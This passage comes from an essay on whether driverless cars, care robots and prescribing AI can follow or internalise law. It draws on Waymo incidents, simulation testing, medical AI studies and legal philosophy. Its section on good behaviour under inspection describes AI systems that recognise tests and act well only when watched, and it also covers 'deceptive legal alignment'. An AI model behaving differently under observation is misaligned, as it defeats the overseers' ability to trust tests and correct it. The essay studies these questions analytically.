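One violation certainly had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The vehicle behind it did the same, making six in all.

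Up to that point the car had behaved better than the drivers around it, and the human it consulted made the mistake. German law requires a driverless car to refuse a supervisor's manoeuvre that would endanger someone. A similar check might have helped here, because the car had stopped for the bus and so had some evidence that the human's answer was wrong.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. NHTSA's finding and Waymo's answer can both be true if the incidents were concentrated in the winter. But the months without citations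 include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

Passing a stopped school bus is a single offence in traffic law, but a car can commit it for many reasons. It may fail to see the lights, misjudge what the bus is about to do, rank two norms wrongly or receive a bad answer from a remote assistant. The November update dealt with how the cars ranked norms. Waymo later worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns, which suggests that the cars also had trouble recognising the signals. A developer can therefore show that it has fixed one fault without showing that its cars now obey the rule. Austin's cameras could test obedience directly, whatever the cause of a violation, but few other traffic rules have a camera at every place where drivers might break them.

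### Tickets for a car with no driver

In autumn 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They stopped the car but could not issue a ticket, because California law at the time required officers to cite a licensed person and nobody was in the driver's seat (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*).

Since 1 July 2026, Californian officers have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains the procedure in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers, hand it to a company representative or send it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked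 the driving as dangerous. The DMV reviews the incident and, if the company fails to correct the problem, can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

This suits a driverless car better than an ordinary ticket does, because the manufacturer can change how every car in the fleet turns, while a fine may persuade one driver to stop making illegal U-turns. But the company has to submit the complaint against itself, and the DMV's memo doesn't require anyone to publish or count the notices. A public count of violations per mile driven, broken down by type, would tell us more about how lawfully these cars drive than almost anything now available.

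Other places still struggle to enforce the law. In Austin, a court handling a driverless car's ticket must work out which company representative to summon, and has few ways to make the company comply with its orders, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). Waymo told Axios that it pays valid tickets like any other driver.

Waymo pays a lot of parking fines in San Francisco, where officers gave it 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Waymo has a little over 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, so the 2026 figure comes to roughly one ticket per car every two months. The fines since January 2025 add up to nearly $1 million, or about $120 per ticket.

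Electrek (2026) treats the tickets as a result of running a large fleet, not as a safety matter. That seems right for a car that overstays in a loading bay, but the violations also include double parking and blocking bike lanes, which can push cyclists into moving traffic. A single address on North Point Street accounts for 577 tickets, and one on Beach Street for 369. Unlike a driver whose bad parking is spread across many places, a fleet can repeat the same bad decision hundreds of times at one kerb. This repetition should also make the problem easier to solve, since the company could stop its cars from using that spot.

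### Closed lanes and police orders

Driverless cars still have trouble recognising police orders. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway while officers cleared debris. A Waymo tried to get around the patrol cars and stayed behind them only after officers blocked its path, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The day before, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on another Bay Area freeway.

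The DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

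Waymo had already tried to correct the problem with construction zones. In May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes. The company stopped using freeways, recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles and returned to freeways in July with new software. According to the recall filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars may have wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first or failed to recognise the construction zone. The first possible cause is much like the fault in the school-bus case.

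Two recalls are a small sample, but in both the company changed its software and its cars went on to break the same rule. Unlike the recalls, the DMV's ban doesn't depend on anyone finding the right fault, but passengers lose the freeway service even on roads with no construction and no police.

### Fewer crashes, but broken rules

Waymo usually defends itself by citing its crash record. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It also claims 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, or about 92% fewer. These are the company's own comparisons, but the advantage would still be substantial if the true reductions were only half as large. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the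 Los Angeles Times found from federal data that crashes per million miles were falling.

So on average, the cars probably do protect life and bodily integrity better than human drivers do. But neither that average nor the absence of collisions in Austin shows that they are safe around school buses. Even if one in ten of these violations led to a collision, there would be an 8% chance of seeing none in 24. Besides preventing crashes, the rule lets a six-year-old cross the road without having to judge whether the approaching car has seen her, and it can do that only if drivers almost always follow it.

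Many human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 violations by Waymos and more than 7,000 by vehicles of all kinds. Waymo is confident that it performs better around school buses than human drivers do. The violation counts can't show whether it does, because they don't include how often each group met a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters and the basis for any belief that its approach complied with each school-bus law (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

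FOX 7 also reported that about 98% of the people who received a citation did not get a second one. A citation thus seems to deter people from repeating the violation, whereas Waymo's software improves only when engineers find out what went wrong. Although that software is in a sense a single driver, its 24 violations cannot fairly be compared with one person's record, because it drives farther in a week than most people do in a lifetime.

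An accident in Santa Monica raises a different problem with human benchmarks. On 23 January 2026, a girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her primary school, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

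That is a real benefit of faster reactions. But the comparison holds the approach speed fixed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 would have stopped it from any speed up to about 16 mph. If the car had approached at 15 mph, with the same reactions, it would have stopped before reaching her.

It was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution, which is a standard rather than a rule. A model of a human who starts at the same speed cannot show whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly there.

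A fleet can therefore be safer than human drivers and still break particular rules too often. Regulators have good reasons to object even when nobody has been hurt. Violations are much more common than serious crashes, so they reveal a fault sooner. The people who benefit may also differ from those at risk. Most of the prevented injuries might be to passengers and other motorists, while schoolchildren face the extra danger at a bus stop. The UK's self-driving test requires both safety and lawfulness.

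### Searching for violations in simulation

Road records contain only the violations that somebody noticed. Researchers can look for others by running driving software in a simulator and trying to make it break the law. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) did this with *LawBreaker*, which tests software against Chinese traffic law written in a formal language. They used it to test Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu.

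LawBreaker generates a traffic situation, measures how close the simulated car comes to breaking each law, and changes the situation to bring the car closer to a violation. For example, if a car passes a light just before it turns red, the next test might start the car slightly further back. The search found 14 distinct violations, and 173 of the test cases ended in accidents. A test that checked only whether the car reached its destination without crashing would have missed violations on trips where it did.

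One article of a traffic law can be broken in several ways, as Waymo's cars showed. *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) identified 13 articles of Chinese traffic law that a simulator could test, with 81 ways to violate them, and 16 articles of Singapore's law, with 43 ways. The paper's method searches for varied violations instead of repeating the easiest one. It made version 6.0 of Apollo break 17% more laws than the best earlier method did, and version 7.0 break 25% more.

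These results do not measure how often a car would break the law in ordinary traffic, because the software deliberately searches for situations where violations are likely. They also concern old versions of one system. The method would be most useful to a manufacturer before each release. A search of this kind might have found the school-bus fault before September 2025 if the tests had included the law on school buses and the simulated buses had behaved realistically enough to trigger the wrong prediction.

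### AI prescriptions in Utah

Health software has begun to do things that the law previously left to doctors. Utah lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Politico reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the AI's first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

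Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample.

The short list is a form of regimentation. The staged review is a test, and its ability to reveal errors depends on how rare they are. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, such as failing to ask about pregnancy before it prescribes a cream that pregnant women should avoid. There is a 61% chance that no such mistake will occur among the first 100 patients. Among the first 500, the chance falls to 8%, so the second stage would probably reveal the problem. By then, however, a pregnant patient may already have used the cream.

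Doctronic's study *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's AI with doctors in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. These results are medically encouraging but provide little evidence of legal compliance, because two patients can receive the same treatment plan when only one has been told about a material risk. The study also did not measure renewals under the Utah scheme.

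### Consent, confidentiality and equal treatment

Researchers have tested language models on some of the legal values at stake in care, though mostly with written cases. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in many versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

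British equality law covers sexual orientation but not income, so the second finding might be unfair without being unlawful discrimination in Britain. The test is a good model for compliance work because it changes one legally irrelevant fact and checks whether the decision changes, so people don't have to agree on what the right treatment would have been.

Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57% of the time, in situations where people would have kept it to themselves. The cases were not specifically medical, and current models are several generations newer, so those rates are of little use for predicting how a care robot would behave today. It is still worth testing whether each new model would announce a missed HIV tablet in front of a patient's nephew.

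*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing consent. The researchers asked language models to judge instructions for robots, and some accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid. A robot that took a walking frame from a woman who needs it would take away her freedom to move without touching her. Models also labelled people described as "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as able-bodied. If a robot had to decide whether to believe a patient's refusal, that bias would affect consent as well as equality.

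None of these studies put a robot in a room with a patient, so they don't show whether it would notice if someone withdrew consent partway through being dressed, or would try simpler words before treating a person as unable to decide.

Health robots have no public record comparable to the cars', which lets a parent in Austin find out how many times Waymos passed a school bus. A family choosing a care home cannot look up how often a model of dressing robot carried on after a resident said no. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. But a robot that pulls a sleeve over the arm of someone who has refused may injure nobody and work as designed, in which case these reports would not cover it.

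Cameras like those on Austin's buses would catch some of these violations, but they would have to film people getting dressed.

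## Can a machine hold the values behind the law, or only conform to its rules?

A camera in a care home could show that a dressing robot stopped when a resident said no, but not why. The robot may treat a refusal as a reason to stop, or it may have learned that stopping avoids a penalty when staff are watching. Robots of these two kinds look the same on film and behave differently only once the staff leave the room. Legal philosophers have debated a similar difference between people for more than a century.

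### The bad man and the puzzled man

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics, but he wants to avoid paying money and going to jail. To him, a legal duty is a prediction of what a court will do, and a fine is much the same as a tax of the same amount. Holmes denied that this view was cynical. He thought the law recorded a society's moral development, and he used the bad man only to keep legal questions separate from moral ones.

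Hart thought this picture left out people who stop at a red light because the rule requires it. An observer at a junction could learn that a red light is a sign that cars will stop, but drivers who accept the rule treat it as a signal for them to stop. Hart called this acceptance the internal point of view. Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that people who accept a rule intend to follow it, criticise others for breaking it, regard such criticism as legitimate, and use words like "ought" and "wrong". Hart also described a "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if somebody tells him what that is, and most designers would presumably like their machines to resemble him.

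On Shapiro's reading of Hart, accepting a rule means having a standing disposition to use it as a guide and as a standard for criticism. It doesn't require feeling compelled or believing that the rule is morally right, so a judge who applies the law only for the salary can still accept it. Engineers can look for such a disposition in a machine without deciding whether the machine is conscious. But that would capture only part of Hart's idea, because Hart was describing a psychological attitude. *The Internal Point of View* (2023) argues that philosophers still lacked an adequate account of that attitude, even in people.

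Hart also distinguished rules from habits. People criticise someone for breaking a rule, but not for departing from a common habit. A model trained only to copy drivers cannot tell the two apart, because it learns only what drivers usually do. When three vehicles in Austin drove past a stopped school bus while a Waymo waited, such a model would have treated them as examples of how to drive.

### Will manufacturers build the bad man?

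Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, predicts that companies that maximise profit will design robots to minimise liability, because they respond to what the law will make them pay. In his main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road in front of a driverless car. The car can either hit them or swerve and overturn, which would injure its one passenger.

Suppose each serious injury costs $2 million in damages. If the company must pay for all the harm its cars cause, hitting the teenagers costs it $10 million and swerving costs $2 million, so the car swerves. Under a rule that denies damages to people whose own carelessness contributed to the accident, hitting the teenagers costs the company nothing, so the car drives into them. The liability rule changes what the car does, even though the moral situation is the same.

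Casey expects the same reasoning in everyday driving. American courts sometimes judge negligence with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If a $50 precaution prevents a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million injury, the expected loss is $100, so a careful company takes the precaution. But if only a quarter of victims ever claim, the company itself expects to lose only $25, so it will skip the precaution if it counts only its own costs.

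Casey is probably right that liability influences manufacturers, but that doesn't mean their cars will calculate it. A company can obey the law purely for profit and still build a car that stops at a red light without weighing the damages it might owe for running it. Hart allowed that people might accept rules out of long-term self-interest, and *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?* argues that his analysis does not in principle exclude an explanation of law based on rational self-interest. A car that estimated damages at every junction would be hard to certify, and its log would be useful evidence for a victim's lawyer. In Casey's own example, Tesla tied the speed of its Autopilot driver-assistance system closely to the posted limit, so the software could look up a rule and did not need to estimate damages.

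Damages would also be a poor guide to the law's values. They usually include lost earnings, so hitting a surgeon costs more than hitting a pensioner. Under Dutch law, a careless 15-year-old may recover only part of their losses, while a careless 13-year-old normally recovers everything. A car that minimised payouts would therefore hit the pensioner rather than the surgeon, and the 15-year-old rather than the 13-year-old. German law forbids a car to weigh people by such characteristics.

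Casey could answer that a ban with a large enough penalty would stop the bad man too. Casey proposes that citizens change the law until a bad robot has as much reason to behave well as a good one. That depends on somebody noticing the violations. If officers ticket one illegal stop in 50, a $120 fine costs the company an average of $2.40 per stop, and the fine would have to be $6,000 to match the effect of a $120 fine for every illegal stop. A city could raise parking fines that much. But when a robot ignores a quiet refusal in a bedroom, the only witness may be a resident who cannot describe what happened, and a fine of any size would fail to deter a violation that nobody can report.

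In a footnote, Casey accepts that insurance, bad publicity and human error complicate the argument, but says they would make the robots' behaviour more nuanced, not more ethical. Publicity clearly matters. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's future cars would save their occupants even if that meant killing pedestrians. Within days of the outcry, the company said he had been misquoted. But if a company's costs include damage to its reputation and objections from its own engineers, the claim that it minimises costs is much less useful for predicting how its cars will drive.

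### What could internalising mean for a machine?

Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems might adopt something like Hart's internal point of view, so that they respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. To help show whether a machine does this, researchers could test whether it uses the law as a reason when it plans, applies it to cases nobody foresaw, follows it when unobserved, and notices when the wording defeats the purpose.

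We can test whether a norm is a reason in the machine's planning by changing only the norm and seeing whether the plan changes. A speed cap fails this test because the engineers did the safety reasoning and the car has only a number. A planner that checks each path against a traffic formula does better, since a different formula would lead to a different path. A car trained with penalties treats the rule more like Holmes's tax, breaking it whenever the time saved outweighs the penalty. A car that used the norm as it is meant to be used in law would ignore a passenger's hurry but take account of a serious wound.

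A supervisor that blocks unlawful actions passes this test for the system as a whole, though the model behind it may have learned nothing about the norm. A language model that reads the law is harder to judge, because it can cite the right section for a decision it would have made anyway. Testers would need to give it an altered statute and check that both its actions and its explanation change.

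To test whether a machine can apply a norm to unforeseen cases, suppose a care robot has a rule against entering the bathroom while someone is undressed. One morning the door is open, and a new mirror in the hall lets the robot's camera see everything inside. The robot obeys the rule by staying in the hall, but it should also turn its camera away to protect the resident's privacy. A robot with only the written rule won't, because the rule doesn't cover reflections. Machine learning can extend a norm to new cases, but it may generalize from the wrong feature, such as avoiding bathrooms instead of protecting privacy. Language models seem the most promising here because they can connect "mirror" with "privacy" without a rule about mirrors, though the robot would first have to notice the reflection.

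### Good behaviour under inspection

Volkswagen's diesel cars show why the third test is hard to run. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests from clues such as speed, air pressure, engine running time, and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is driven on laboratory rollers. The software let the emissions controls work fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

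More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed those too. The results accurately described only how the cars behaved when the software had detected a test.

Volkswagen designed its software deliberately, but a machine could learn a similar pattern in training without anyone intending it. Suppose a dressing robot earns a point for each minute it saves, and loses 20 points for continuing after a refusal only if a member of staff is there to record the refusal. The robot can score best by stopping for refusals when staff are present and carrying on when they aren't. Kolt and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes recognise safety tests. They also warn of "deceptive legal alignment", in which developers trying to improve a system's score on legal tests inadvertently steer it towards violations that are hard to detect.

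Fixed rules have an advantage here, because a rule with no information about observers cannot change when someone is watching. But Volkswagen's software was ordinary code written by people, so an inspector would have to check the whole program, including anything that can switch the rule off. For trained models, testers can compare behaviour with and without signs of a test. They could use actors in two bedrooms that are identical except for a visible supervisor in one. If the robot ignored 1% of refusals in the supervised room and 6% in the other, testers would learn more from the difference than from either figure alone. Even then, the robot might recognise that the people were actors. The cameras on Austin's school buses avoid this problem by recording ordinary traffic.

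### When the wording defeats the purpose

A rule's wording can forbid something its purpose allows. The fall rule for the home robot ALMI, for example, stopped the robot from calling help for an unconscious person. The wording can also allow something the purpose forbids. If a rule bans video recording in bedrooms, a robot might use a depth sensor to build a detailed three-dimensional outline of an undressed resident, which is arguably not video. The bad man would see this as a loophole, but a machine that held the value of privacy would treat the outline as the same kind of intrusion as video.

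Formal rules encode the law's wording but not its purpose, which stays in the designers' notes. A machine that follows them can therefore apply a rule where it defeats the purpose, or fail to apply it where the purpose requires it. A trained model may learn something of the purpose if its examples are varied enough, though nobody can easily tell what it has learned. A language model can at least compare a rule with the reasons for it, and the main risk is that it will interpret the purpose to suit the task it has been given.

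A machine that notices a mismatch between a rule and its purpose should not always be free to act on it. A robot that discovers the depth-sensor loophole can decline to use it, since declining harms nobody. If it concludes that a ban on touching serves no purpose today, it should ask a human, because a mistake would affect the person it touches. People don't always follow a law's purpose either. Kolt and colleagues observe that lawyers routinely exploit loopholes for their clients, so a machine that did the same would be acting much like some respected professionals.

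### Does anyone know what following a rule is?

Even a machine that passed all four tests might be following a different rule from the one its designers intended. If a car has stopped at 10,000 red lights but has never been tested on 29 February, its behaviour fits both "stop at red" and "stop at red except on 29 February". The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem about people, and philosophers still disagree about the answer. Prakken, citing a book on the subject by Bartosz Brożek, notes that rule-following is a deep and complicated problem well beyond AI, and thinks research on lawful machines could benefit from a general theory of it.

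People manage without a theory because they share enough training and common sense to continue a rule in roughly the same way. Designers can't assume that a machine shares these. They can at least read the rule in a hand-written formula, but with a trained network they have to rely mostly on tests, which always leave some dates untried.

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar and one of Kolt's co-authors, proposes a more practical aim, which she calls normative competence. A normatively competent system can work out what a community treats as acceptable, including how its institutions settle doubtful cases, and adjust its conduct accordingly. This aim suits the law well because legal rules are incomplete, and courts and officials keep filling the gaps. A competent care robot moved to another country would look for the local law on consent and for whoever had authority to interpret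 it.

Competence is easier to test than acceptance, since testers can compare the robot's predictions with what courts or regulators decide. But Holmes's bad man is also very good at predicting what courts will do. He could pass this test and still drive through the red light when he expected to get away with it. Designers would need to give the machine both the competence and a reason to follow the rule when nobody will enforce it. Hadfield's aim therefore complements the third test but doesn't replace it.

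### Why a well-disposed robot would still need rules

Immanuel Kant thought that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they were intelligent enough. In *Even Angels Need the Rules* (2016), Pagallo argues that even perfectly moral robots would need law, partly to coordinate. For example, two considerate cars that meet at a narrow bridge might each wait for the other indefinitely. Both value safety and the flow of traffic, but these values don't determine who goes first. A rule giving priority to the car going uphill would solve the problem, and so would the opposite rule, as long as both cars followed the same one.

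The robots would also need what Hart called secondary rules, which govern how people make, change and repeal the rules about conduct. If the uphill rule started to cause queues, each car might calculate that another rule would be better. But the cars could not safely switch one at a time, so some authority would have to announce the change.

Pagallo adds that agreement on ethics does not settle what the law already covers. Under the principle that there is no crime without a criminal law, everyone might agree that a robot had done something terrible, yet no offence might apply. Legislators also face a deadlock. If they make companies pay for all harm regardless of fault, companies may avoid testing robots in public, and nobody will collect the data needed to write better rules. Japan responded by creating special zones with relaxed regulation, starting in Fukuoka in 2003, where people and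 robots could meet under real conditions. In *Three Lessons Learned for Intelligent Transport Systems that Abide by the Law* (2016), Pagallo recommends the same approach for driverless cars, though he accepts that people may still disagree about the rules afterward.

A machine that held the law's values would still have to conform to rules those values don't determine, such as which side of the road to drive on. The four tests matter most where the rules don't cover a situation or nobody can enforce them.

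### Where outward conformity is not enough

Much of the law requires only that people conform to its rules. Holmes gives the example of two people who sign a contract for a lecture but leave out the date. One assumes the lecture will be within a week, and the other whenever he is ready. The court interprets the contract to mean within a reasonable time, and both are bound by that although neither meant it, because what they signed matters more than what they thought. Traffic law is similar, so for a driverless car, internalising the law's values is mainly a way to get reliable behaviour.

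Many crimes require intent or some other kind of fault as well as prohibited conduct. Kolt and colleagues say this requirement does not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. Pagallo imagines a company that goes bankrupt because its directors relied on a robot's bad assessment. The directors may lack the dishonest state of mind required for fraudulent bankruptcy, and most legal systems have no way to attribute one to the robot.

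Good faith matters in contracts too. On Pagallo's account, if a care home's robot orders 10,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100, and the supplier must have realised this was a mistake, the care home should be able to have the contract annulled. A court would examine what the supplier knew and would not need to decide what the robot meant.

Care for a patient who lacks capacity is the hardest case for a machine that only conforms outwardly to the law. The Mental Capacity Act requires whoever decides on the patient's behalf to consider the patient's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, as far as these can reasonably be discovered. A robot that happened to choose what the patient would have wanted, without considering any of this, would not have done what the Act requires. When the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, the Act also forbids the decision-maker to be motivated by a desire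 to bring about the patient's death, so whether a doctor acts lawfully in withdrawing treatment can depend on the doctor's motive.

Nobody should let a robot make that decision on present evidence, but the reason for a choice also matters in ordinary care. Kolt and colleagues describe proposals to give AI systems a duty of loyalty like that of a trustee, who must act in the other person's best interests. Suppose two acne creams would suit a patient equally well, and prescribing software recommends one because its manufacturer pays a commission. The recommendation would breach this duty even if the patient's skin cleared up just as quickly. An auditor could detect this by moving the commission to the other cream, keeping the patient's details the same, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

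## Is the law the right standard, and who decides what it means for a machine?

Instead of the law, a care robot could follow its owner's orders or principles that its manufacturer wrote. Obeying the owner is not enough, because a son might tell the robot to hold his mother's arms down so that it can wash her faster. The manufacturer's principles could forbid that, but then a company would be deciding how strangers may be treated. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemini to show how strongly the public can object to a company's choices. In early 2024, Gemini drew German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse, and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Google had only wanted more varied pictures, but critics concluded that its employees' politics had shaped the product.

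O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate source of limits than ethics. Elected representatives pass statutes, independent courts review them, and people broadly agree on where to find the law but not on where to find ethical rules. Kolt and colleagues add that the law has methods for weighing competing interests, such as proportionality tests, and that the public can comment on draft regulations and serve on juries.

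The law also has a way to settle new cases. If lawyers disagree about whether the Mental Capacity Act lets a robot hide a confused man's car keys, a court can decide and give reasons that guide later cases. When engineers disagree about whether "respect autonomy" allows it, their employer decides.

This argument is strongest for statutes. Some of the rules a driverless car must follow have less authority. For example, the UN's drafters left the definition of a careful and competent driver largely to industry, and a manufacturer's definition does not gain the authority of a parliament just because a regulation refers to it.

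### Is law the only legitimate source of values?

John Nay, founder of the company Norm Ai, accepts that law partly reflects who held political power, but argues that it still offers the most legitimate account of society's values that a computer could use (Nay, 2022). A commenter on an online version of the argument, *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, rejected the idea that law is the only legitimate source. The commenter wrote that laws are sometimes unjust or inhumane, and that they differ between countries and even within them, as those on reproductive rights do.

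The commenter seems to be right about "only". In a footnote to *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay concedes that AI will also need ethics where the law is silent or prejudiced. To recognise a prejudiced law, a designer needs a standard to judge it by. Sometimes the law supplies one, as when a court strikes down a statute that violates the constitution. When it doesn't, the designer has to get the standard from somewhere else, so law is one source of values among several.

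Kolt and colleagues make the more modest claim that law is a lower bound. On this view, manufacturers can fill some gaps in the law themselves. For example, no statute forbids a robot from sighing when a man asks for a third cup of tea, but a manufacturer can add a rule about manners without conflicting with any law. Other gaps matter more because of the number of machines. One driver who circles the block to avoid a parking fee does little harm, but a thousand empty cars doing so could jam a city centre without breaking any traffic rules. Legislators can close such a gap, but usually only after it has caused harm.

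Unjust laws are harder to reconcile with the idea that the law is a lower bound, which leaves machines room to do better. Suppose a country's law lets a husband order treatment for his wife against her will. A robot can lawfully refuse to give it, because the law permits the treatment but does not require it. But if the law also requires every prescriber to tell the husband when his wife receives contraception, prescribing software can keep her secret only by breaking the law.

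Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about laws that entrench inequalities, since a machine that chooses which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of law. They mention the option of aligning AI with international human rights where domestic law violates them. That might protect the wife's privacy, though someone would still have to interpret the right.

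Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, replies that legislators should reform a flawed law for everyone, and that its flaws don't justify giving AI different rules. That is reasonable for an outdated speed limit, but it doesn't help the wife much, because she needs her prescription this month. The manufacturer's only lawful way to avoid the problem is to keep its software out of that country, but she would then have to see a doctor bound by the same law.

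### Machines that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They are most concerned about agents working for governments, where lawsuits are a weak deterrent. The agents they describe can do anything a person can do at a computer, so the proposal fits prescribing software better than a dressing robot. If a clinic manager tells the software to skip a legally required check before renewing a strong painkiller, it should refuse.

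O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. An obvious objection is that a machine is a tool, and only its user can have duties. They reply that people blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, evaluates their idea of legal actors without personhood and looks for analogues in existing law, including Spain's.

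Many legal duties depend on what someone knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring a system's knowledge and intent from evidence, as courts already do with people. A court could treat the system as knowing whatever information it received while working on the case, and could infer its intent from its instructions and written reasoning. If prescribing software received a patient's record that mentioned a pregnancy on page 400, it would count as knowing about the pregnancy. A court would expect less of a doctor with ten minutes to read the record, but the stricter standard seems fair for software that can read all of it.

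The proposal does not cover every law. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is far more important for AI agents to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and they doubt that agents should avoid every action that might be unlawful. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1* (O'Keefe, 2022), set out a procedure, which Boeglin reproduces, for doubtful cases. The agent does not do anything clearly illegal. If an action may be illegal, the agent asks a human or AI adviser about the likely legal consequences, weighs them against the benefit to the person it serves, and then decides.

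That last step makes the agent reason like Holmes's bad man again, at least in doubtful cases. Suppose it is unclear whether a care robot may legally share a resident's sleep data with an insurer. The care home would earn £5,000 and the expected fine is £500, so the robot shares the data. It should also weigh the resident's interest in privacy, whatever the fine.

A critic of the post argued that if a law is obviously a good idea, an AI that follows human preferences will do what the law requires anyway. That depends on whose preferences the AI follows. The son wants his mother washed quickly, and the law of battery exists partly to stop people like him from acting on such preferences.

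Refusal also has limits as a safeguard. Doing nothing is the right result when an agent refuses to send a fraudulent email, but a robot that stops halfway through lifting someone out of the bath creates a new danger. A carer who does nothing can be as much in breach of duty as one who does the wrong thing. Health robots would therefore need a list of things they must still do as well as a list of actions to refuse.

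### The law as a coach

Boeglin thinks most writers have treated law as an umpire that calls a foul when an AI system misbehaves. He argues that law could also be a coach, because lawyers have spent centuries working on how to get one person to act properly on behalf of another. In Boeglin's example, someone asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date in May 2027. The top-rated room costs $1,000 because the Indianapolis 500 is on that day, and an equally good hotel in the next city is much cheaper. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers guidance on which room to book, though no criminal statute determines the choice. For instance, an agent who should realise that an instruction could have conflicting meanings ordinarily has no authority to act on it before asking.

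A care robot could use that lesson every day. When a woman says "not the blue one", she may mean the blue cardigan or the blue pill, and the robot should ask her which. If it guesses wrong about the cardigan, no judge would find that it broke the law, but she would still be wearing one she didn't want.

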